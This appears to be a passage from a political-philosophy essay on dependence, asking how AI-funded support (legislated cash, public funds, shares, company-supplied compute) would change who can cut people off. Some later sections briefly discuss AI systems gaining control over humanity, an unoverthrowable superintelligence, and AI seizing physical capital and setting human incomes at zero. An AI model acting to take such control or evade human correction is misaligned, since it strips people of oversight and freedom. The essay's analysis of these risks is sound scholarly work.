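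Amy Wax, an American law professor, objects to the argument from universal dependence for a different reason. In *Social Welfare, Human Dignity, and the Puzzle of What We Owe Each Other*, she accepts that nobody is self-sufficient but denies that this puts all dependents on the same footing. She defends a principle she calls *conditional reciprocity*. A community promises to help members in trouble, and in return they must not ask for help they could reasonably do without.

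Wax thinks this principle explains why the public judges some people who live on support more harshly than others. Pensioners have already worked, and people too disabled to work have a good excuse. A widow who never had a job did her share at home, and her husband's contributions were meant to protect her as well as him. An idle heir takes nothing from the common fund. But someone who could work and chooses to live on that fund instead uses up money that others set aside for misfortune.

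Kittay could reply that a mother raising a child alone is already doing her share. Wax answers that gardeners, buskers and graffiti artists could then claim public money too. But caring for a baby, unlike busking, is necessary to keep someone alive. Wax admits that views about whether mothers should have jobs have changed, and that her principle cannot settle the question by logic alone. MacIntyre accepts part of her case. According to *The Political Implications of Alasdair MacIntyre's Claims of Dependent Rational Animals* (Bielskis 2012), MacIntyre's idea of justice is that people who can reason and act independently should receive according to what they contribute, and dependent people according to what they need.

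Reciprocity is a serious argument about who deserves support, but it has little bearing on the provider's power. Congress took away Ephram Nestor's pension even though he had paid his contributions. Wax's principle could even give providers more power, because somebody has to judge whether a claimant has made a reasonable effort. The principle also requires people to work only if they can. If no employer had any use for human labour, everyone would have as good an excuse as someone whose disability prevents them from working.

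### An infant, a pensioner, an heir and a courtier

An infant, a pensioner, an heir and a king's favourite may all live entirely on what others provide, but we would not worry about them equally.

| | Who can stop the support? | Could she or he get it elsewhere? | Does the provider need her or him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infant** | Her parents, though neglecting her is a crime | Only if another adult acts for her | They usually love her |
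| **Pensioner** | The legislature, but not a clerk | Perhaps, from savings or family | Not individually, but pensioners vote |
| **Heir who owns houses outright** | No one person | Yes, she can sell and invest in something else | Her tenants need somewhere to live |
| **Favoured courtier** | The king, at any time | Seldom on the same scale | Only until the king prefers someone else |

Most of the complaints about Grantley do not apply to the infant, although she is the most dependent of the four and her parents have a great deal of discretion over her. She is too young to flatter her parents or keep quiet about their faults, nobody expects her to repay them, and nobody looks down on her for being a baby. Her only problem is exposure, which varies with the law. A Roman father could decide whether to bring up a newborn child or abandon it. A father who abandoned a newborn today would face prosecution,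 and the state would find the baby another home. Roman and modern babies need care equally badly, so the Roman baby was worse off because of what the law allowed her father to do.

A pensioner has more to fear from a change in the law than from the official who pays her. An heir who lives on rent is dependent too, as Cockburn insists, but she doesn't have to please anyone in particular. If a tenant threatened to withhold the rent unless she changed her vote, the tenant would face eviction.

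A courtier is richer than most pensioners but has much more to worry about. Thomas Wolsey, said to be a butcher's son, became Henry VIII's chief minister and one of the wealthiest men in England, and gave the king his palace at Hampton Court. In 1529, after Wolsey failed to get the pope to annul the king's marriage, Henry dismissed him and seized most of his property. Wolsey died the next year on his way to face a charge of treason. He would have been much safer if Henry had needed a court's permission to dismiss him, if another king could have taken him in, or if nobody else could have done his job.

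Dependence becomes the kind of harm that people object to in Grantley only when someone can change or stop the support at will, without having to answer for it, and can manage without the recipient. The harm is greater the more the recipient would lose by leaving. Shame can hurt people even when nobody has this power over them, as it hurts some claimants with firm legal rights. But a courtier to whom the king keeps giving houses may live at the king's mercy for years and feel no shame.

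## How AI-funded support changes who needs whom

Henry VIII could dismiss Thomas Wolsey because other men could do Wolsey's job. Suppose AI systems could do nearly everyone's job and produced almost all goods and services, including new AI systems. People would live well on the output, but hardly anyone could earn a living, because a machine would do the same work better for less money.

AI is still a long way from replacing most workers. American companies attributed about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). By comparison, American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that building data centres has created 319,000 construction jobs. Layoff figures leave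 out people whom companies never hired, and young technology workers are having particular trouble. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a forecast that many of the cuts will not come until a recession. Even then, most people would still have jobs. Optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) think most workers will never be replaced, since earlier waves of automation also created new jobs.

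### What each side would need

In Emerson's terms, a person living on AI output would depend completely on the provider, because she would need it for food, clothing and housing and would have no wage to fall back on. The provider would depend on her only for what she could withhold. In the past, ordinary people could withhold their labour, taxes and military service.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people as well as they do in large part because they need people's work and cooperation. Voters and shoppers influence them deliberately, but states also had reason to educate and consult the people they relied on, however those people voted. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without its people.

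Pay for work has taken about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would go to the owners of AI unless somebody redistributed it. Governments would also lose most of what they raise by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise, as a share of national income:

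(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, such as machines and software, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the most a government can raise by taxing work is 46 per cent of national income when capital takes 40 per cent of income, and 1 per cent when capital takes 99 per cent. In the second case, the government would have to tax AI companies or their sales instead, and that revenue would keep coming in even if its citizens were ill, uneducated or on strike.

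Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a ruler could avoid such refusals by using drones and robots designed to obey him completely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A company that kept human managers might lose business to rivals that didn't, and a state that kept human officers might fear losing a war. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, or get richer, but have less and less say in the economy and the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment involves deprivation, which a government could prevent by paying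 everyone out of AI profits. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over the people it paid.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

Some writers call a similar danger the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that supposedly makes oil-rich countries less free and less developed. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains, every industry could become like oil extraction, because owners could produce wealth by renting AI workers instead of hiring people. Today a government that builds a school gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay taxes. If AI did the pupils' future jobs, the government would not get that money back. Writers who warn of the intelligence curse expect governments and companies to stop investing in people who no longer bring in money.

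Some oil states have looked after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to threats of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had good reason to win people over. Fear of revolt may therefore lead a ruler to look after people he does not need, but an automated army could reduce that fear.

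AI could also reduce a government's need for its people more completely than oil has. Kuwait still needs workers, even if most of them are migrants, but AI and robots could replace the migrants too. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, while a government funded by AI might never have that reason.

Oil lies in particular places, so a government can easily take control of it. AI systems can run wherever there are chips and electricity, so more people might be able to own some. The kind of government a country has when the money arrives may also matter. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for democracies that get rich from AI, though their citizens would lose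 more bargaining power than Norwegians did, since Norway still needs workers and taxpayers.

### What would remain of Emerson's four operations

Emerson thought weaker parties could reduce someone's power over them by wanting less of what that party provides, finding another source, giving the stronger party status or forming a coalition.

People could reduce their dependence on a benefactor by wanting less, but only up to a point. Someone can give up holidays or a larger house but not food or insulin, and a benefactor can put the most pressure on her by threatening to withhold what she can't give up.

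Finding another source is more promising. A family with its own land, solar panels and robots could feed itself even if everyone else cut it off. It would also need control of the robots, because a manufacturer that could disable them remotely would be a new benefactor. People without wages would find it hard to buy land, particularly if data centre operators could outbid them. They would have to buy it while they still had jobs, or be given it by somebody else.

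Votes and public approval are forms of status that weaker parties can give with little effort, and politicians want them. Machines can't replace voters as long as the law counts only human votes.

Coalitions would be much weaker, because a general strike would not trouble a provider whose machines did all the work. One proposal would restore the power to strike by making automated factories depend on regular electronic authorisation from the public. The factories would stop if, say, more than a quarter of people withdrew theirs. But the strikers would be living on the factories' output, and whoever guarded the factories might be able to remove the device that checked for authorisation.

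People can still withhold their labour, so they are in a better position to bargain for lasting rights now than they may be later. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. Workers who expect to be replaced may already be willing to settle for too little. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their job asked for slightly less. The survey cannot show that fear of AI was the reason, since general pessimism could explain both answers.

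Who the provider is also matters, because a government, a company and an AI system would need different things from people.

| Benefactor | What it might still need from people | How that need could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Elected state | Votes, and officials and soldiers who respect the result | One person gains control of automated police and administration |
| Company | A government's permission to operate, and a good reputation | The company gains power over the government |
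| AI systems | Whatever their goals lead them to want | Their goals change, or they find a substitute |

### An elected state

In response to fears of disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Few of them have jobs or could fight in a war, but democratic governments have supported them for generations and are often afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. However, pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need and who expect to draw pensions one day, and there has not yet been a democracy whose whole population lived on pensions.

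People without jobs would also have more time for politics. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that self-government has always been short of citizens' time, and that Athenian democracy worked as far as it did because a body of citizens had enough of it. AI could give everyone that time, though the paper does not predict that they would spend it on politics. But Athens also needed its poorer citizens to row its warships, and an anonymous Athenian critic of democracy in the fifth century BC conceded that they deserved their influence for this reason. Citizens living on AI output would have free time as the Athenians did, but their state would not need them for its defence in the same way.

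People could also keep the right to vote without having much control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while automated processes make the decisions that matter. Suppose voters elect a new housing minister because they dislike how the state allocates homes. She asks one AI system to draft a better policy, another to assess it and a third to carry it out. If nobody in her department understands the results well enough to question them, electing her may not change the policy. She could also use AI to explain the policy to voters, but they would have to trust the explanation.

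The government would also depend on whoever paid its taxes. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies can already avoid tax by moving profits to countries with lower rates. A state that got most of its revenue from three AI companies might struggle to refuse them a favour, even one most voters opposed. It could still threaten to seize their data centres, which are much harder to move than profits.

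Voters have power over a government only while the people or machines that control the police and the army respect election results.

### A company

A company that supported people directly would answer to its shareholders and to governments, but the people it supported could not vote it out. It might be able to end someone's support by closing her account. Pullman's tenants could at least hurt the company by going on strike, because they built its railway carriages. If machines had built the carriages, the company could have evicted every tenant without losing any production.

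Companies would not need people as customers if the companies themselves funded those people's incomes. Suppose a company gives a woman $100 and she spends it all on the company's food. The company has its $100 back but no longer has the food, so it would have been richer if it had given her nothing. She is a useful customer only if someone else supplies her money. If there were several companies, each would want people to have money to spend but would prefer its rivals to provide it. A government could tax them all to pay for people's incomes, but the companies as a group would still be giving away goods. They could instead sell to one another or to a few wealthy owners.

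A company would still need electricity, land and legal protection, so a government could make it treat recipients fairly. The company might also want a good reputation, or its owners might be generous. If there were several providers, recipients could move between them, but the providers, like Taylor's charities, might have little reason to compete for recipients.

### The AI systems themselves

People might also lose control of the AI systems and live on what the systems chose to give them. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since asked how to ensure that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would be kind to us. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that kindness would not be enough, because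 on Pettit's account of freedom, people who have a benevolent master are still not free.

Sparrow considers a superintelligence that consults people and only carries out their decisions, as a civil service should. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt, so people could never be more than advisers.

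Another possibility is an AI that will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would be free only if its design made it *unable* to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with the limit would count as an agent. Fixing its goals would also be dangerous if its designers had misunderstood what was good for people. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

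Readers who think only the probability of harm matters will not accept this conclusion, since a very reliable superintelligence might be safer than any human government. Sparrow's argument gives them only a reason to check how reliable the superintelligence is. But even they should recognize that people would have little protection if that check was wrong. No court could remove humanity from the care of a superintelligence, the way it can remove a baby from abusive parents, unless other AI systems were powerful enough to enforce the order.

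If an AI system really could not choose to withhold support, it would be more like Blunt's automatons than a master, and so would not be a benefactor in the sense used here. The benefactor would be anyone who could still change its instructions.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on their investments, as retirees do, in an economy run by machines. The machines would have reason to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws among themselves. This is plausible while human and machine property are so closely connected that seizing one might make the other insecure. But American settlers also relied on property law among themselves, and their government still took the Lakota's land. Machines could similarly learn to distinguish between their property and ours.

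Being an owner also means more than receiving dividends. A shareholder who can dismiss the managers has power over them, but a person who receives dividends from machines she cannot sell or switch off is closer to one of Grantley's residents, even if she formally holds shares.

### Would anyone bother to withhold support?

If AI made goods extremely cheap, a benefactor would save very little by cutting anyone off. Suppose that supporting everybody takes half of an economy's output. If output grows a hundredfold and the amount of support stays the same, that support will take only 0.5 per cent. A provider that objected to paying half its income might not notice the smaller share.

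This is a good reason to think that greed would matter less, but benefactors have often withheld support for other reasons. Kuwait could easily have afforded to keep supporting its exiled critics' families, and Congress revoked Ephram Nestor's pension for reasons other than a need for money. Cheap support could even make punishment easier, since a provider that did not need the recipient's work would lose nothing by cutting off the support.

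AI would not make everything cheap, because the amount of land is fixed and data centres might compete with people for energy. A government that believed it was in an arms race might also think half a per cent of output was too much to spend on support.

Abundance could help more by making it easier to find another provider. If a few inexpensive machines could feed a town, a rich foundation or foreign government could easily step in, so no single benefactor could demand much. But this would require several people or organisations to control the machines, energy and land. If one company owned them all, people would still have only one place to get food, even if it cost almost nothing to produce.

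### Exposure, compliance, debt and status

Of the four claims people might make about Grantley, AI would make exposure to withdrawal the most serious. When Ontario ended its income trial, recipients could look for work. In an economy with no jobs, people who lost their payments would not have that option, and the provider would have less reason to want them back. Their exposure would depend on who could stop the payments and whether anyone could overrule that decision.

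Pressure to comply might not grow as much. Peronist brokers wanted votes and Pullman wanted docile workers, but a provider that needed nothing from people might ask nothing of them. An elected government would have more reason to make demands because it would need their votes. That need protects voters as a group, but it can also tempt politicians to threaten them individually. AI could also make monitoring easier than it was for the brokers Stokes studied. If a voter's whole living were at stake and software could search everything she wrote for signs of disloyalty, even a small chance of being caught might keep her quiet.

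People would probably feel less indebted by Gouldner's standard, because AI-funded support might cost the provider almost nothing. Recipients could also argue that AI's output is partly theirs, because it learned from what millions of people had written. A company that constantly reminded recipients of its generosity might make them feel more indebted.

Shame might fade if everyone received the same support and nobody had to prove that no employer wanted them. But work gives people more than an income. In Jacobs's survey, only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, and a fifth would keep it even if offered 120 per cent of their salary to leave. Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey. Among the 17 per cent who valued their job mainly for status, 55 per cent said that if they left, they would look for other work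 or do something similar, such as starting a business. In a fully automated economy, they would have to compete at something other than work.

That may be possible. Computers have been better than the best human chess players for decades, and people still admire chess champions. A champion in Grantley might be more famous than any of the trustees, but she would still need their money to buy food.

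## Comparing ways of supporting people from AI output

A chess champion in Grantley would have less to fear from the trustees if she owned part of the foundation's endowment, or if a court could order them to pay her. Several leaders of AI companies have suggested ways to support everyone if AI takes most jobs, but they disagree about whether people should get cash, shares or computing power. The choice would affect how easily someone could cut off a person's support.

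### What AI companies and politicians have proposed

Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, has called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). He also expects poverty to disappear, so that nobody will need to save, according to Knight (2026), *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would first try to slow job losses, for example with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Governments could fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, or they could give everyone an investment account. Anthropic introduces its own framework on a page with the same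 title. It reserves basic income and public ownership of shares for a time of unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain of the right answers in that case.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved away from cash. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their value each year, payable in shares, and distributing both shares and money to every adult. In 2024 he wondered about "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get part of the computing power behind a future model to use, resell or donate (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*). By April 2026 he believed less in basic income than he once had. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes his new preference for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". She objects that company-run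 support could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations.

OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI, though its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas in it early and exploratory. Companies would donate the shares, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of their stock, according to industry estimates reported in Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require them to hand over half. His Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that 5 per cent of the fund each year would come to just over $1,000 per person. Paying everyone $3,000 a month would require a fund about 35 times as large. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)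 describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Economists have compared such plans mostly by their effect on inequality. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. A government could tax that income and share the proceeds equally. A 50 per cent tax would halve the gap between any two people's incomes, and a 100 per cent tax would close it. Giving everyone an equal share of the capital, which economists call *universal basic capital*, would also close the gap. As in Lawton and Grantley, incomes would be the same under the full tax as under universal basic capital, but under the tax a few people would still own all the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect those owners to lobby for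 a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits.

The choice of tax also affects how much people would receive. Irwin and colleagues favour a *token tax* on AI use, under which a company might pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of AI output it sold to consumers. Growiec and colleagues think such a tax would become irrelevant in the long run, because hardware would be scarce and software would earn very little. A law that tied people's income to a token tax could then guarantee them a share of very little revenue.

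### Five forms of support

These proposals suggest five basic forms of support. The table applies the four questions based on Goodin's conditions to each, assuming that nobody can fall back on a job.

| | Could recipients hurt the provider? | What would they lose? | Where else could they turn? | Who could stop the support, and who could restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash set yearly by a legislature** | Yes, by voting | Their whole income | Savings or relatives | A majority of legislators; voters could replace them |
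| **Cash fixed by a constitutional formula** | Yes, by voting | Their whole income | Savings or relatives | Only a constitutional amendment; courts could order payment |
| **Dividends from a public fund** | Indirectly, by voting | Their whole income | Savings or relatives | The legislature, unless the fund pays automatically |
| **Individually owned, saleable shares** | Barely | Dividends, and perhaps the shares | Other investments | Directors could stop everyone's dividend; courts protect ownership |
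| **Compute or services from a company** | Barely | The service and any income from reselling it | A rival, if one would accept them | The company; courts only if a contract or law gives a right |

Voters can remove legislators who cut their income, and politicians who wanted to amend a constitutional formula would usually need voters' support. A fund's managers seldom face election, so voters can punish only the politicians who appoint them. Shareholders also vote, but a person with a millionth of a company's shares has too few votes to influence its directors. A company that gives away compute saves money when a recipient leaves, unless it needs a good reputation or a government pays it for each person it serves.

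People living on cash or fund dividends would lose their whole income if the payments stopped. A shareholder who lost her dividends would still have shares to sell, unless the company had failed. Someone living on compute would lose her income and might also lose the company AI she relies on for medical advice or for help appealing the decision. Amodei proposes that anyone facing hostile government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A recipient in a dispute with an AI company could need the same right.

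Savings and relatives can support most people only for a while. A shareholder can avoid relying on one company by selling some of her shares and buying land or shares in other companies. A person with a compute allowance can switch companies only if a rival offers her an allowance or accepts the one she has. If every AI company excluded the same people, those people would have no more choice than recipients of charities that all adopt the same rules.

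The forms differ most in who can stop the support. A simple majority can usually cut a payment that a legislature sets each year, whereas an amendment to the American constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A fund could have either kind of protection. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. Legislators would still have to vote for the payments, as with Alaska's dividend, although Sanders's office says the bill would "guarantee" that everyone benefits from AI. Directors can stop dividends but can't take away people's shares. A company that supplies people with compute can stop serving them unless a contract or a law prevents it.

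### A recipient joins a protest

Suppose Nadia lives in the United States on $3,000 a month, an illustrative figure, and joins a lawful march against whoever provides it.

If Congress sets Nadia's payment each year, no official may stop it because she marched, since American courts treat that as a penalty on speech. But Congress could end payments to anyone convicted of obstructing a road, and a prosecutor might charge her with that. She would hear about the new law before it took effect and could challenge it in court, though Ephram Nestor lost a similar case. An official might also use a pretext, such as a missing form. She could then demand a hearing, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* perhaps only after the money had stopped. Until the hearing she would have to live on her savings, and she would have none if she had believed Musk's prediction that nobody will need them.

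If the constitution promised every adult resident the same payment, Congress could not exclude convicted protesters. An official could still claim that Nadia's form was missing, so the drafters should also require payments to continue until a court has ruled. Even then, she would depend on the government to obey its judges and its constitution, and a government can stop doing so. Kuwait's emir, for example, suspended parts of his country's constitution in 2024.

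Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would manage the fund, but Congress would decide whom to pay. So Nadia would be no safer than if Congress set her cash payment each year. She would have the same right to a hearing and the same savings to live on. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss officials with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. A fund that had to pay every resident automatically would protect her better. But everyone's dividend would fall if AI shares did, so if Nadia marched to slow AI down, her neighbours might see her as a threat to their income.

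If Nadia owned shares that paid 4 per cent a year, she would need $900,000 worth to receive $3,000 a month. The company's directors could not lawfully stop her dividend while paying everyone else who held the same kind of share, but they could stop everyone's with little notice and for almost any business reason. She would have little chance of overturning that decision in court. She could still sell $3,000 worth of shares a month to buyers who would not care whether she had marched, and this would support her for 25 years if the price held.

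A company that supplied Nadia with $3,000 worth of compute could punish her much faster. Contracts for online services commonly let a company suspend customers it decides have broken its rules. If the company decided that Nadia had used its AI to plan a trespass, it could suspend her the same day and judge her appeal itself. A court might ask only whether the company had followed the contract. If she paid her rent by reselling compute, she would have to live on savings until she won or found another supplier.

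Fortune (2026) reports that Altman imagines companies selling intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. American regulators generally make electricity companies warn customers before disconnecting them. A legislature could require the same of AI companies, and let people like Nadia appeal to someone outside the company before it cuts them off.

### The limits of ownership

Nadia's shares protect her well against the company but less well against the state. In February 2022 Canada's government declared an emergency to end protests against Covid-19 restrictions. Lorry drivers had blocked streets around parliament for more than two weeks, and other protesters had blocked border crossings. The government ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the blockades. Banks needed no court order, and the people affected could not sue them for complying. The banks froze about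 280 accounts holding nearly C$8 million, using names from the police.

Most of the accounts were open again within about a week. The finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, said that people could get theirs unfrozen by leaving the protests. The protesters had done much more than join a march. A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had been entitled to declare an emergency, but the inquiry criticised the lack of a proper way to get accounts unfrozen.

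In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable. He also found that the order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because banks could freeze accounts without meeting any objective standard. Freezing a joint account could also leave a protester's spouse unable to buy necessities. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026. Even the first ruling came almost two years after the accounts were frozen, too late to help anyone who had needed the money for groceries.

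Owning the money in their accounts did not protect the protesters. A similar order could stop Nadia from spending her income under any of the five forms, because cash, dividends and the proceeds from selling shares or compute would all normally reach her through a bank.

A company can also reduce an owner's stake without touching her account, by issuing new shares to someone else. Sanders's bill would require a company with 100 million shares to issue another 100 million to the fund, which would reduce a 1 per cent stake to half a per cent. Whenever the company later issued a share to anyone else, it would have to give the fund another, keeping the fund's stake at half. Nadia's stake would have no such protection. The government could also tax her dividends, and a 90 per cent tax would leave her with $300 a month.

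People can lose property by selling it, too. From 1887 the United States divided much of the land on Native American reservations into individual plots, many of which the owners could eventually sell. By 1934 about two-thirds of this land, or 27 million acres, had passed to other people, often because the owners needed cash, owed taxes or fell victim to fraud. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer their basic capital, because otherwise it would stop reducing inequality. But people who cannot sell their shares are stuck with a company even if they distrust it. In 1994 the economist John Roemer suggested a compromise, in which citizens would receive coupons that they could move between investment funds but not exchange for cash.

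Nadia would also need someone to enforce her claim to machines she had probably never seen. Growiec and colleagues warn that an AI system that disregarded human property rights could take all the physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, "potentially at zero".

### The price of security

Legislators who set a payment each year can raise it in a recession or cut it to fund a war. A formula in the constitution removes that freedom, so a mistake in it could last for decades. Suppose a constitution fixed the payment at $3,000 a month when the average income was $6,000. If average income then grew by 20 per cent a year, the payment would fall from half of the average to about 8 per cent in ten years. The drafters could instead link the payment to income from capital, but then it would fall in a slump, when people might need it most.

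A fund that owned half of every large AI company would make everyone's living depend on one industry. It might also make the government reluctant to restrict dangerous AI, because that could reduce the dividend. To prevent this, Sanders's bill directs the commissioners to promote public safety even at the expense of profit, but they might then have less to pay out. OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest in the wider economy, according to The Decoder, which would spread the risk.

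Once people own shares, a government cannot easily redirect that wealth to someone who becomes disabled and needs more, or to children born after the distribution. It would have to tax the owners or create new shares. A company can change a compute allowance much more quickly, for example by giving people access to a better model. But recipients bear the risk that the allowance will lose its value. If everyone tried to resell compute at once, its price might fall too low to cover anyone's rent.

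Ranking the five forms by dependence would not settle which is best. Someone with three children might reasonably prefer a payment of $3,000 a month that Congress could cut to one of $300 a month that nobody could cut. The ranking would also vary between countries, because a constitutional formula gives little protection where judges obey the president, and shares give little where companies can cheat small investors. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with full control of powerful AI, which is a reason not to rely on either for a whole income. If Nadia received half of her income under a constitutional formula and half from shares in several companies, Congress could not easily stop the first half and no single company could take much of the second. An order to her bank could still stop her from spending any of her income.
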